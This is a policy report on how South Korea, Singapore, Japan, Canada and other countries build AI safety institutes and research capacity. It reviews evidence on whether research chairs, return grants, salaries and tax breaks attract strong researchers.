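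South Korea's approach has drawbacks. Teams that know when the next test is coming can prepare for it, so scores may improve faster than the models do. South Korean models also trail the best American ones, which makes them less useful for finding out what the most dangerous systems can do. Finally, the government is promoting the same models it tests.

The institute is tiny for this workload. In September 2026 the South Korean business daily Edaily reported that it had just six technical evaluators. The competition had begun the year before with five teams, so a full round could have left each evaluator with almost a whole model to test. Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) compares those six with 34 in the United States and 200 in Britain. The British figure is almost certainly the UK AISI's whole workforce, since that institute reports a little over 100 technical staff.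 Counting only technical staff, Britain still has more than fifteen times as many as South Korea. Edaily adds that the Korean institute's budget and computing power fall well short of Japan's.

The Japanese and Korean institutes have started to share their work. They held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 researchers and engineers (Akinai, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*). The Korean side presented its model evaluations and its work on multimodal red-teaming, which attacks models through images or sound as well as text. Institutes this small have an obvious reason to divide the work, and a shared test would also show whether two teams get the same result from the same model.

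### Singapore specializes in testing and verification

Singapore has a narrower aim, which is to become a trusted tester of AI systems. The government would like companies that want to use AI to have their systems tested properly, but according to Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, they ask, "who can I trust as a tester?" The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's digital regulator, was already working on tests for deployed systems. The government's AI safety institute is housed within Nanyang Technological University.

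Much of the recent activity has come from outside government. The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) began as a local centre and now recruits specialists in AI agents, verification and frontier model evaluation internationally. It has built a prototype for inference verification, which drew attention at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Inference means running a trained model, and verifying it means checking that a data centre is running the model its operator has declared. In one common design, inspectors re-run a random sample of recorded queries on hardware they trust and look for answers that don't match. A treaty between the United States and China would need tools like this, and Singapore is a sensible place to develop them because both sides visit.

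Neo Research, a project that developed within the hub, published an independent audit of DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest Chinese models. Because the model is open-weight, Neo did not need DeepSeek's permission, a pre-deployment agreement or government backing. The UK AISI tested the same model's cyber abilities, so readers can compare the results where the tests overlap. Chinese media covered Neo's audit, and it reached an audience in China that a British or American government report might have struggled to reach. The coverage does not prove that the audit was good or that DeepSeek changed anything because of it.

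In late July 2026 FAR.AI, a Californian non-profit that does AI safety research, chose Singapore for its first office abroad. Singapore had released an updated version of its international research priorities earlier that month. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because an office takes longer than a few weeks to plan and FAR.AI may have had other reasons. The move brought Singapore a whole organisation, with a research agenda and management. It may be easier to attract scarce senior researchers as part of an existing team than one at a time. The risk for the host country is that a branch office can close quickly.

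### Japan has an institute but a disputed focus

Japan founded its institute, AISI Japan, in February 2024, three months after Britain founded its own. The institute's own account, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)概要と2024-25成果* (2026), describes its job as supporting public and private efforts to use AI safely. It studies evaluation methods and standards for the government, serves as a hub for companies and universities, and works with other research institutes. Twelve ministries and agencies and five related bodies take part. The secretariat sits inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to both the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. By this description, Japan's institute is a coordinating office with some technical staff, and is less like a laboratory than Britain's.

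Its output fits that role. In September 2024, seven months after its founding, the institute published guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming. AISI Japan's *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) groups its later work into evaluation methods, standards and conformity assessment, international cooperation, and use in industry. The institute leads the joint-testing track in the international network of safety institutes. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic to share good practice in evaluation, develop tools and benchmarks, and exchange views on where the technology is going. The published summary doesn't mention pre-deployment access.

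The institute has few staff and little money. A government comparison counted 31 staff, including people who also hold a post at the promotion agency or at RIKEN, the national research institute. Even the director, Akiko Murakami, took the job while an executive at the insurance group Sompo. The comparison lists ¥380m from a supplementary budget, against Britain's initial £100m, or about ¥20bn. The British money was meant to last longer, so the ratio of roughly fifty to one overstates the gap. In January 2026 the economy ministry said that weak staffing and funding kept the institute from performing its safety and security functions adequately. The ministry's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) is a plan to strengthen it "fundamentally" by pooling people, expertise and money from government, industry and universities. That would bring in help quickly, but it would probably also mean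 more shared posts.

An engineer at a Tokyo start-up has argued publicly that Japan's deeper problem is the lack of a strategy for the field, and that more money would change nothing without one. The start-up has a contract with the institute and the Cabinet Office to build an environment for evaluating frontier models, and the engineer had worked on the project for about two months. Singapore chose verification and Philippine groups chose technical governance, the engineer says, but nobody abroad can tell which problems Japan most wants to solve. The engineer also complains that the institute's staff are missing from the panels where their British, American and Korean counterparts argue about methods. In the engineer's view, a good researcher therefore has no reason to move to Tokyo, whatever the salary, because there is no visible career there.

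That last claim is too strong. An office of 31 people, many of them with second jobs, would struggle to carry out even an excellent strategy. The engineer also spent only a short time with the institute, and someone who has drafted a strategy for Japan is not a neutral judge of whether Japan needs one. But the institute's own description partly supports the criticism. It lists functions such as "hub" and "support", which are useful to 17 participating bodies, but no research question that a specialist abroad would recognise as their own. The UK AISI recruited people before it had any results by offering them a specific task, testing frontier models from inside a government. The ministry's plan would probably achieve more if Japan first appointed a senior researcher full time and let that person choose the topic.

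### LawZero and the non-profit route

The largest public investment in Canadian AI safety has gone to a non-profit, LawZero. Bengio launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with US$30m, and two months later it had raised more than US$35m, including a grant from the Gates family's fund (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia. In September the governments of Canada and Germany promised several times as much as LawZero had raised in its first summer, with C$150m from Canada and €100m from Germany (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). News reports gave the total as C$300m, but LawZero's announcement said "up to" that amount. If Canada pays its full share, LawZero will receive one and a half times as much federal money as the Canadian AISI.

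LawZero is trying to build Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own. Most companies are developing agents, which pursue objectives by taking actions. Bengio's system would instead estimate how likely statements are to be true. Developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm before an AI agent acts and stops the agent if that probability is too high. LawZero has yet to show that it can make the guardrail reliable when the agent is very capable, which is the main difficulty. The Canadian and German money will let it try at a larger scale. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) describes plans for dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, built with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C, and for a new office in Berlin.

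Funding Scientist AI is a much more concentrated bet than funding CIFAR's two dozen projects. If it works, Canada will have helped pay for a method of making AI safer, something most institutes don't try to develop. If it fails, much of the money will be lost, although the researchers and computers will remain.

LawZero says it chose a non-profit structure to protect itself from market and government pressures. Two governments and the world's leading AI chip maker now support it. None of them has an obvious reason to distort the research, but Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, has already praised the investment for ensuring that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms". LawZero's independence will depend on the conditions attached to the grants.

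LawZero also owes a lot to earlier public spending. It grew out of Mila, which Bengio founded, and many of its researchers have links to the institute. The Canadian government had been funding Mila since 2017 as part of a national AI strategy that has cost about C$742m so far. A country without such an institute could copy LawZero's legal form in a few weeks but would have trouble finding researchers to staff it.

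### Training programmes and the proposed African institute

Countries that can't afford any of this have started with teaching. In Tokyo, more than 20 students have taken ARENA, a hands-on course in technical AI safety, and the organisers have extended the classes to Taipei and Hong Kong. Tokyo also has at least one small independent safety lab where people can go on to do research. But a course this size is a first step, and some of its best graduates will probably leave for better-paid jobs in the United States.

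Safe AI Philippines' training has had early results in policy, though not yet in research. Yanro Ferrer, a graduate of its AI governance course, became a legislative researcher in the Philippine House of Representatives and introduced the phrase "catastrophic risks of AI" into the congressional record for the first time, through a resolution on safety standards. In July 2026, the group appeared before a House working group and proposed an AI Resilience Institute to audit systems and set standards. A small group could make progress partly because this kind of governance work needs little computing power and no access to unreleased models.

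Latin American governments have focused more on law. Schwab and colleagues note that five of the eleven non-member countries that negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention were Latin American, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Technical training in the region is small in scale and comes from groups such as the student-run Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub.

No African country took part in those negotiations. Africa has training and research groups, including the ILINA Program in Nairobi, but in August 2025 it still had no dedicated AI safety institute. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for the whole continent, which would test locally developed models, study risks in the region and advise governments. The paper also calls for benchmarks in more than 25 African languages and an early warning system for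 AI-generated disinformation, so that people could spot, for example, an inflammatory fake in Oromo before it led to violence.

Of 41 African countries in a global index of responsible AI, only 11 showed any activity on safety, accuracy and reliability. Kenya was the only one to show activity in all three of government policy, government action and civil society, and is the only African member of the international network of institutes. That would make Kenya a natural host for the institute, although Segun and colleagues don't specify a host, a budget or a hiring plan.

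Segun and colleagues see computing power as a serious obstacle, since Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. Some work does need a lot of hardware, such as studying the inside of a large open-weight model. But a team that tests a commercial model with questions in Swahili uses the developer's machines and pays by the query, so a modest grant would be enough to begin building the language benchmarks. Finding senior staff may be harder. Segun and colleagues say that diaspora experts, universities and civil society groups do much of the existing work on African AI safety. A new institute could recruit from this pool, but many of these people already have good jobs.

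### Which approach produced usable research soonest?

Japan was the quickest of these countries to publish something others could use, releasing its guides seven months after its institute opened. The UK AISI published its first test results about six months after becoming an institute, but its team had already been working for several months as a taskforce. Japan's guides give advice on how to test and contain no findings about particular models. They would help a company decide how to check its chatbot, but someone worried about what a frontier model can do would not learn much from them.

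Singapore's approach looks like the best one for a latecomer to copy if it wants findings about powerful models. Neo Research, a small group with a clear speciality, audited one of the strongest open-weight models without needing anyone's permission. South Korea's tests give a government information more regularly, but about weaker models. Canada awarded its first grants within seven months, about as fast as Japan published its guides, but one-year projects that began in mid-2025 could not finish before mid-2026. Canada's alignment grants are newer still. It would be unfair to call Canada's approach slow on this evidence, because alignment research took the UK AISI much longer than evaluation did.

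Recruitment from abroad played little visible part in any of the early work. Japan borrowed staff from other public bodies. The Canadian grantees whose careers are easiest to trace, such as Bengio, Kong and Jiang, already had posts in the country, and the Philippine groups grew locally. CIFAR can fund foreign experts, but its grants do not require anyone to move. A middle power that already has some good people can therefore start without recruiting abroad.

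Organisations recruit foreign researchers later, when they want to grow. SASH began recruiting internationally after it had established itself in Singapore, and LawZero is expanding its international team now that it has funding. Relocation is one of the main difficulties of recruitment, and LawZero's Berlin office lets European researchers join the Canadian organisation without moving there.

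## Do chairs and return grants attract strong researchers?

Research chairs and return grants usually attract good researchers, but seldom the ones with the best alternatives. Recruits tend to publish more after they move, largely because the award pays for a laboratory and a team. It is less clear that the host university gains much beyond the recruits' own papers. Nearly all the evidence comes from fields such as biology and chemistry. Canada's is the only large recent scheme that has published a full list of its recruits, and none of them is identifiably an AI safety researcher.

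### Who accepts the offer

The best-studied return grant is China's Young Thousand Talents programme, which started in 2010 and recruits scientists under 40. It offered a tax-free payment of 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) and a start-up grant of one to three million yuan, according to Inside Higher Ed. Recruits had to work in China full time, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). The wider Thousand Talents Plan often let people keep their American posts, which drew suspicion in Washington. Researchers of any nationality could apply to the Young Thousand Talents programme, but Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* reports that very few non-Chinese researchers took part. The programme is therefore mainly evidence about bringing Chinese researchers home.

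Shi, Liu and Wang's *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (*Science*, 2023) examined the program's first four cohorts, from 2011 to 2013. It compared 339 scientists who accepted an offer with 73 who received one but stayed abroad. The figures below come from a summary by Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, titled *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*.

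| At the time of the offer | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year (2010 dollars) | $4,439 | $30,365 |
| Rank in productivity among comparable US-based scientists | Top 15% | Top 10% |

The researchers who accepted were good, and more than half had doctorates from the world's top 100 programmes in their fields. Their ranking against comparable researchers is rough, because the comparison group is early-career researchers in the United States with Chinese surnames, but the error would have to be large for these recruits to be mediocre. Those who accepted and those who declined differed fairly little in their publications but greatly in their jobs. Most recruits were postdocs or research fellows in someone else's laboratory, while most of those who declined already had their own. Yanbo Wang,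 a co-author of the study, told an interviewer that the programme appealed much less to people who could already fund independent research overseas.

Canada tried to recruit more senior researchers. Its Excellence Research Chairs, launched in 2008, are each worth C$10m over seven years, which the host university has to match. The *Evaluation of the Canada Excellence Research Chairs Program* (2020), by the federal research councils SSHRC and NSERC, analyses 26 chairholders from the first two competitions. In the ten years before their awards, they had published an average of 11 papers a year, compared with 6.6 for similar researchers who came from abroad for the country's standard senior chair, worth C$200,000 a year. Of the excellence chairholders' papers, 29% were among the most-cited tenth in their fields, compared with 22% for the other group. So a country can attract established leaders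 if it pays enough, although Canada awarded only 29 of these chairs in the two competitions.

In AI safety, the closest match to the typical Chinese recruit is a postdoc, or a junior researcher at a company, who has ideas but no team. A return grant would probably appeal to many of them. But the field most lacks senior people who can supervise others, and they resemble the group that turned China down. A senior researcher at a frontier developer may already have a team, a lot of computing power and early access to models. Such people can be recruited, since Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK AISI, but he did not move for a chair.

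### Did their work improve?

To measure the effect on output, Shi and colleagues compared the recruits with 419 Chinese scientists who had stayed in academia overseas, because the 73 people who declined were too different from the recruits to begin with. *China's Young Thousand Talents program found to be largely successful* (Yirka, 2023) reports that the scientists who stayed overseas had attended college in China and taken doctorates at the same foreign institutions, in the same fields and at around the same time as the recruits. HKU Business School (2023), where Wang works, adds that the two groups had very similar early publication and citation records.

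After their return, the recruits published 27% more papers than this comparison group, including 144% more as last author and slightly fewer as first author. In most laboratory sciences the last author runs the group, so the 144% difference is mainly because the recruits had become heads of laboratories while many of their peers abroad still worked for someone else. That matters to a country that wants new research groups, but it does not mean that the recruits made 144% more discoveries.

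Recruits had 2.4 times as many last-authored papers as their peers. Stanford SCCEI reports that this falls to 1.4 times once the researchers adjust for funding and team size, so those two factors account for roughly 70% of the excess. After the adjustment, the recruits "barely outperformed" scientists abroad on papers of all kinds, in the study's words. I think it would be a mistake to read this as debunking the programme, since the money and the students were what it offered.

 

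Selection makes all these estimates uncertain. Matching can pair people with similar publication records, but not people with similar ambition, family ties or job prospects. If the selectors were good at spotting scientists about to do their best work, those scientists would have pulled ahead wherever they lived, and some of the measured benefit would have occurred without the programme. The sample also includes only recruits who spent at least five years in China, so it leaves out those who struggled and left sooner. Both problems would make the programme look better than it was. However, people with poor prospects abroad had more reason to accept, and if their careers would have stalled there, the true benefit is larger than 27%. A lottery among equally qualified finalists would settle the question, but governments rarely want to give prestigious awards that way.

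A later study by Huang, Cheng and colleagues, *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China*, covers 1,563 recruits from seven cohorts and compares some of them with scientists who also moved to China but without the award. This separates the effect of the award from the effect of moving. The award-holders published about 0.9 more papers a year and received about 18% more citations. However, only 555 recruits had a close enough match for the comparison of publications, and the selectors may still have seen something in the winners that a publication record does not capture.

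Huang and colleagues also found that the benefits were larger in experimental fields, among which they count computer science, and smaller in mathematics. Evaluation research needs engineers and computing power, so it probably resembles the experimental fields, while more theoretical alignment research may resemble mathematics. Scientists who changed research direction were less likely to exceed the median in publications and citations over the next five years. A country that recruits machine-learning researchers and asks them to take up safety should expect a similar dip. The change may still be worthwhile, especially since part of the loss in citations probably occurs because the researchers' reputations are in their old field.

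The output of researchers holding Canada's excellence chairs improved less than one might expect for the money. It rose by 22%, from 11.6 to 14.2 papers a year. Researchers from abroad with the standard senior chair increased theirs by 28%, from 8.6 to 11, on about a seventh of the federal funding. The evaluators suggest that the excellence chairholders were already near their maximum output, lost time building new laboratories, and used their freedom to attempt riskier work. These explanations are plausible, and the share of the excellence chairholders' papers among the most-cited tenth rose slightly while it fell for the other group. But with only 26 excellence chairholders, it is hard to tell whether the explanations are correct.

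### Does leaving the United States lower a researcher's output?

Governments recruiting from the United States need to know whether researchers do worse work after leaving. Comparing those who leave with those who stay is misleading, because the best researchers get more American job offers. *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2016) avoids this problem by using visa rules that require some foreign students, but not others, to go home after an American doctorate. These rules lead similar people to different places.

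They found that being outside the United States greatly reduced research output in poor countries but made no difference in rich ones, which is encouraging for most of the middle powers considering AI safety programmes. However, a 2009 version covering 446 scientists, *How Important is U.S. Location for Research in Science?*, found that even in the richest countries, scientists outside the United States were last author less often and collaborated less with Americans. Publications fell most among those who would normally have been expected to stay in America, the people the latest recruitment drives are trying to attract. But the scientists in the study had to leave, whereas someone who accepts a chair has chosen to go and arrives with money.

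The visa rules are an imperfect experiment. A commentator on Kahn and MacGarvie's companion study, *Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation*, noted that Fulbright students, who must return home for at least two years, do not appear to be a random sample. If they were weaker students to start with, the true loss from leaving would be even smaller than estimated.

Other research finds a larger benefit from being in the United States. In *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues estimate that making it easier for top foreign talent to move to the United States could raise the global scientific output of future cohorts by 42%. Their evidence includes International Mathematical Olympiad participants from developing countries, many of whom want to study in America but cannot. This is consistent with Kahn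 and MacGarvie's result for poorer countries, but it is little guide to how a move from Boston to Toronto would affect a researcher's output.

These findings may not fully apply to AI safety. The scientists Kahn and MacGarvie studied earned their doctorates in the 1990s and early 2000s, when a good university in a rich country could supply most of what they needed. Today's most capable AI models belong to a few companies, mostly American, and losing contact with their staff could hurt a safety researcher's work more than a chemist's. It would matter much less to someone who studies open-weight models.

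### Did the host institution gain more than the recruit's own papers?

The main finding of the Canadian evaluation is that universities with an excellence chair published 13.3% more in the chair's field, or roughly ten extra papers a year. That increase is the chairholders' own output, most of which came from a few exceptional teams. Host universities averaged 92.1 papers a year, which is 13.3% more than the 81.3 they averaged without the chairholders' papers. Similar Canadian universities averaged 82.8, so the hosts led only when the chairholders' papers were counted.

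This test is a bit strict, because it also excludes papers that colleagues wrote with the chairholder. The median team had 29 members, and 96% of host universities said the chairs had helped them grow. But universities have an interest in praising a programme that gives them C$10m grants, and almost half of the team members who answered a survey were already at the university before they joined the team.

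Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2014), in *Why Stars Matter*, found much larger benefits. They followed 255 departments of evolutionary biology from 1980 to 2008 and compared those that hired a star with those that did not, before and after the star arrived. Output rose by 54% on average, and by 48% without the star's own work. Part of this was because departments got bigger, and the increase was 26% after adjusting for size.

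The main benefit of hiring a star came from the people hired afterwards. The average quality of new recruits, measured by their past publications and citations, rose by 68%, and by 434% among recruits in the star's own area. An increase that large probably means that some departments had previously hired weak researchers in that area. Existing colleagues did not become more productive overall. Those working on related topics improved by 49%, but those on unrelated topics seem to have done slightly worse, perhaps because resources moved away from them. Most of the improvement among existing staff depended on how closely the star worked with colleagues, but the effect on recruitment did not depend much on this.

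Stars may prefer departments that are already improving, but Agrawal and colleagues found no sign of rising output before the star arrived. They also checked for growth elsewhere in the same university, and used a measure of how many stars were likely to move to a given university in a given year, which should affect a department's output only through hiring. They acknowledge that none of these checks is conclusive, but together the checks make the result hard to dismiss. The published version, *How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017), also reports no overall gain for existing colleagues.

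The most likely reason Canada's chairs did not have the same effect is that a star contributes mainly by improving later hiring, which requires posts to fill. The Canadian grants paid for one leader and a team for seven years and were not renewable. Between 2013 and 2017, the median number of students and other junior staff on each team rose from 26 to 37, but the number of faculty members fell from six to four. The evaluation also came early, when some of the chairs were still in progress, whereas Agrawal and colleagues could follow departments for eight years after a hire.

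A government building AI safety capacity would therefore do better to fund a senior researcher together with several permanent posts that the researcher can help fill. This may work especially well where little AI safety research exists, since Agrawal and colleagues found larger effects at lower-ranked institutions. Evolutionary biology resembles AI safety in that it mixes theory and experiment and does not depend on access to a particular facility. But it had many more qualified applicants, so a senior AI safety researcher would have fewer good candidates to attract.

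Of the 2,336 research outputs that chairholders in the Canadian evaluation reported for 2016 and 2017, only 12 were public policy or government publications. Only three of the chairholders interviewed, about a fifth, said they had had an opportunity to advise public bodies. One said that academics had fewer chances to advise government in Canada than abroad. Similarly, a university chair in AI safety could easily produce respected papers that the national institute never uses, unless the appointment includes a formal role in testing or advice.

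### How long recruitment takes

Excellence chairs were slow to take effect. The evaluation found that many chairholders started about three years after the government announced the competition, and some candidates took other jobs in the meantime. Chairholders then needed time to build a laboratory and recruit students. Results also came slowly in China, where Huang and colleagues found that award-holders' output initially differed little from that of other returnees. The gap grew over five or six years, reaching about three papers a year in the sixth.

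If Lord Tarassenko is right that 12 months covers about three generations of frontier models, a chairholder recruited at the Canadian pace of three years would arrive about nine generations after the government decided to hire one. By comparison, the UK AISI went from one frontier researcher to pre-deployment testing in about eight months. Recruiting faster has drawbacks too, since the one-off Canada 150 chairs had such a short summer application process that universities lost candidates who could not decide in time.

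### The 2025 and 2026 drives to recruit from the United States

To speed things up, Canada launched a C$1.7bn initiative called Impact+ in December 2025. Its main component is 100 research chairs, now named after Eddie Goldenberg, for which universities nominate candidates from abroad. Government of Canada's *Canada Impact+ Research Chairs and Canada Impact+ Emerging Leaders* (2026) reports 192 applications for chairs in the first round, with nominees from 19 countries. On 27 August 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) announced 64 winners, with C$504m in funding over eight years. One in three applications succeeded, which is a high rate, but universities had presumably already rejected weaker candidates.

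Sixty of the chairs are worth C$500,000 or C$1m a year, and the other four are worth C$1.5m. The Canadian Press' *Canada recruits dozens of foreign scientists, researchers, poaching many from U.S* (2026) reports that most of the winners work in the United States, including all four with the largest awards. They are not in Canada yet, and will begin their programmes in July 2027, according to University Affairs' *Ottawa announces 64 new research chairs in international talent attraction strategy*. The Government of Canada's *Canada Impact+ Research Chairs Competition* originally scheduled results for June 2026 and the start of awards for September 2026. The new start date is ten months late and about 19 months after the launch, but that is still much quicker than the excellence chairs.

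Five of the 64 chairs have AI in their titles. They cover semiconductors, ecology, complex materials, environmental monitoring and electron microscopy, so most of them appear to apply AI to another science. None of the titles mentions AI safety, alignment or the evaluation of AI models. The closest match is probably Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar moving to McGill, whose work on large technology platforms also contributes to "transparent AI governance", according to McGill University (2026). Titles are a crude guide, and some of the other recruits surely use AI or could contribute to safety research. On the public evidence, though, Canada has not recruited any AI safety specialists with its C$504m.

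The application figures do not show whether any university nominated an AI safety researcher. About 16% of first-round applications, or some 31 people, were in "advanced digital technologies", a category that also includes fields such as quantum computing. Universities had reasons to choose other fields. University Affairs' *Feds launch $1.7 billion international talent attraction program* explains that most universities could request no more than C$2m or C$3m a year in total, enough for two or three large chairs across all subjects. Canada also has a separate network of CIFAR AI chairs, which had grown to 143 by May 2026 (CIFAR, 2026).

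The researchers' own motives may matter more. Chloé Arson, who is moving from Cornell to McGill to study underground energy systems, said there was no large-scale American funding for projects like hers. Others cited political interference in science. These concerns give AI researchers in the United States less reason to leave, because companies will pay for much of their work. As in China, the offer appealed most to people who could not get the same support where they were.

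In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched Choose Europe for Science with €500m for 2025 to 2027, and President Emmanuel Macron promised another €100m from France. Britain followed with a £54m Global Talent Fund intended to bring in 60 to 80 researchers. These figures are budgets and targets, not counts of researchers who moved.

In March 2025, Aix-Marseille University opened a €15m programme for researchers in the United States and received nearly 300 applications. By June it was introducing eight researchers in the final stages of joining. A single university with its own money can evidently move much faster than a national competition. But the programme concentrated on climate, health and the social sciences, and its early results are evidence of demand among researchers under political pressure, not of demand among AI safety researchers. The European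 and British totals do not identify AI safety recruits either.

Canada's second round attracted 158 applications for chairs, 24% of them (about 38) in advanced digital technologies, according to the Government of Canada's *Eddie Goldenberg Research Chairs of Canada and Canada Impact+ Emerging Leaders* (2026). About 36 chairs remain across all fields, so a few more AI researchers may be among the winners. The initiative also has C$37m for 63 early-career researchers, whom universities are to recruit over the following year. Early-career researchers are more like the people who accepted China's offer, and AI safety has more of them than established leaders. However, each award is worth C$100,000 a year for six years, which would barely pay for one assistant, and the Chinese results suggest that young recruits do well mainly when they can build a team.

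## Do pay, tax breaks and visas bring researchers in?

Better pay brings skilled people into a country, and studies of tax breaks in Denmark and Italy show sizeable effects. Attracting AI safety researchers is harder because frontier companies pay so much that even a complete exemption from income tax would not close the gap. A government can outbid universities for these researchers, but it will mostly attract company researchers who are willing to earn less.

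### The pay gap

Job advertisements are the best public evidence on what safety researchers earn, although they list pay ranges, not the pay people accept. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* offers $380,000 to $500,000 a year for training and testing AI agents in San Francisco. Pay in OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) starts at $295,000.

Anthropic's pay seems to have risen. An older version of its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* job listing offered $315,000 to $340,000 in San Francisco, and the March 2026 version offered $350,000 to $500,000. For the same job in London, the advertised range was first £250,000 to £270,000 and later 260,000 to 370,000, presumably in pounds. The newer ranges are much wider, so they may simply cover more levels of seniority.

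The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a call for specialists in controlling AI agents, offers pay on the institute's usual technical scale. In August 2026, the Alan Turing Institute (2026) advertised fixed-term research posts at £45,505 to £58,482.

| Employer | Place | Advertised salary | Company shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent safety | San Francisco | $380,000–$500,000 | On top |
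| OpenAI, misalignment | San Francisco | $295,000–$445,000 | On top |
| Anthropic, alignment | San Francisco | $350,000–$500,000 | On top |
| Anthropic, alignment | London | £260,000–£370,000 | On top |
| UK AISI | London | £65,000–£145,000 | None |
| Alan Turing Institute | London | £45,505–£58,482 | None |

London gives the clearest pay comparison because taxes and living costs are the same. Anthropic's newer salary range there starts about 80% above the UK AISI's maximum and at more than four times the top Turing Institute salary. The Turing Institute is a charity that pays roughly what a university does, but the Turing posts compared here were not specifically in AI safety. Specialist safety non-profits set their own pay, so the Turing figures are a poor guide to what an organisation such as LawZero offers.

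Company shares make the gap much bigger. OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million per person across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025 (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). Anthropic's total employee costs averaged $106,920 per person per month in the third quarter of 2026 (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That is nearly $1.3 million a year, so most of it is presumably shares.

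Both averages cover all staff, and a few very large awards can raise an average a lot, so a new safety researcher may get far less. But even a quarter of OpenAI's average, added to a $400,000 salary, would nearly double it.

### How economists measure the response to pay

Economists summarise the response with an elasticity, which in these studies is the percentage change in the number of people who move divided by the percentage change in the share of pay they keep after tax.

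Suppose a country taxes foreign researchers at 50%, and 100 of them arrive each year. It then cuts the rate to 40%, so they keep 60 cents of every euro instead of 50, which is 20% more. If 120 people now arrive each year, the elasticity is 1. If 140 arrive, it is 2. Because elasticity compares proportional changes, an elasticity of 1 in a country that used to attract five researchers a year would mean the same tax cut brought in one more.

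### Denmark's tax scheme for high earners

Since 1991, Denmark has offered highly paid newcomers a flat tax rate, originally for up to three years. In *Migration and Wage Effects of Taxing Top Earners*, Kleven, Landais and colleagues (2013) studied the scheme's first two decades, when the rate was about 30% for people who would otherwise have paid about 55%.

To qualify, a newcomer had to earn more than about 99% of Danish workers, or roughly €103,000 in 2009. Kleven and colleagues could therefore compare foreigners who earned just enough with foreigners who earned slightly too little. After the scheme began, the number in the first group doubled relative to the second. The increase built up over about five years and then lasted. It implies an elasticity between 1.5 and 2, which is very high.

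The scheme probably cost the Danish treasury little, because many of these people would not otherwise have paid Danish tax. Kleven and colleagues calculate that a rate of about 35% would raise the most revenue from highly paid foreigners, which is about what users of the scheme already paid, counting taxes on what they bought. Other countries lost revenue, though. Danish employers also received part of the benefit, since the pre-tax pay of eligible foreigners fell by 5% to 10%.

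Danes call this the Researchers' Tax Scheme, and researchers can join without meeting the earnings threshold, but the study leaves them out. Finance, sport and entertainment are overrepresented among the people it covers. Kleven and colleagues also expect a weaker response in countries that start with more highly paid foreigners than Denmark had.

### Italy's tax breaks for people who return

Italy's general scheme reached a much broader group. From the end of 2010, graduates born in 1969 or later who came home after at least two years abroad paid no income tax on 70% to 80% of their earnings. For someone earning €100,000, tax and social contributions fell from 43% of earnings to 14%. Beneficiaries kept 43% more of their pay on average.

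Bassetto and Ippedico (2026), in *Tax Incentives and Return Migration*, measured the change in the gap in return rates between graduates born before and after the eligibility cut-off. They then subtracted the same change among people who had only finished high school. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all young Italians abroad, or all graduates. They found an elasticity of about 0.9. Roughly a quarter of the eligible people who returned would otherwise have stayed abroad, and those people came mostly from the upper half of the earnings distribution.

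The other three-quarters would have returned anyway but also got the tax break, so the scheme was expensive at first. Bassetto and Ippedico model a group of 4,000 returnees, about 960 of whom came because of the scheme. The treasury's cumulative loss peaks at €181m in the fifth year, or about €190,000 for each of those 960. If half of them stay on after their tax break ends, the treasury breaks even around year 25. By year 30 it is €107m ahead, with an uncertainty range from a €97m loss to a €312m gain. The model excludes any benefit that returnees bring to colleagues or employers.

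Italy made the scheme more generous in 2019 and cut it back at the end of 2023 as costs grew. *Tax break clampdown adds to Italian brain drain fears* quotes Controesodo, a pressure group for expatriates, which called the repealed benefits "one of the main elements" in deciding whether to return. That may be true of the 2019 rules, but under the 2010 rules the tax break was decisive for only about one returnee in four.

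A separate Italian scheme is more relevant to AI safety because it is for researchers. Since 2004, researchers of any nationality who have worked abroad for at least two years have been able to move to Italy and pay tax on only a tenth of their research income, originally for three years. For a professor earning €120,000 in 2011, that saved about €45,700 a year. Creanza's *‘Returning Brains’* found that eligible researchers rose from 2% to 12.5% of new university hires. The share who came from abroad but did not qualify rose by less than two percentage points, so a general increase in hiring from abroad can't explain most of the change. Some researchers may have stayed abroad a little longer to qualify.

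The eligible recruits were better than other new hires on average, but about a third were less productive than the group they joined. Groups that hired a much stronger researcher improved. About half of the gain came from the recruit's own work, and most of the rest came from better local researchers joining the group. Existing members did not become more productive, and Agrawal and colleagues found the same when departments hired stars.

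Creanza estimates that the treasury gave up about €960m between 2004 and 2019, and that the total has since passed €1.2bn. Only around €150m of the €960m went to people in universities, because researchers in private companies also qualify. A country that copied this scheme to attract a few dozen AI safety researchers would spend most of the money on other people.

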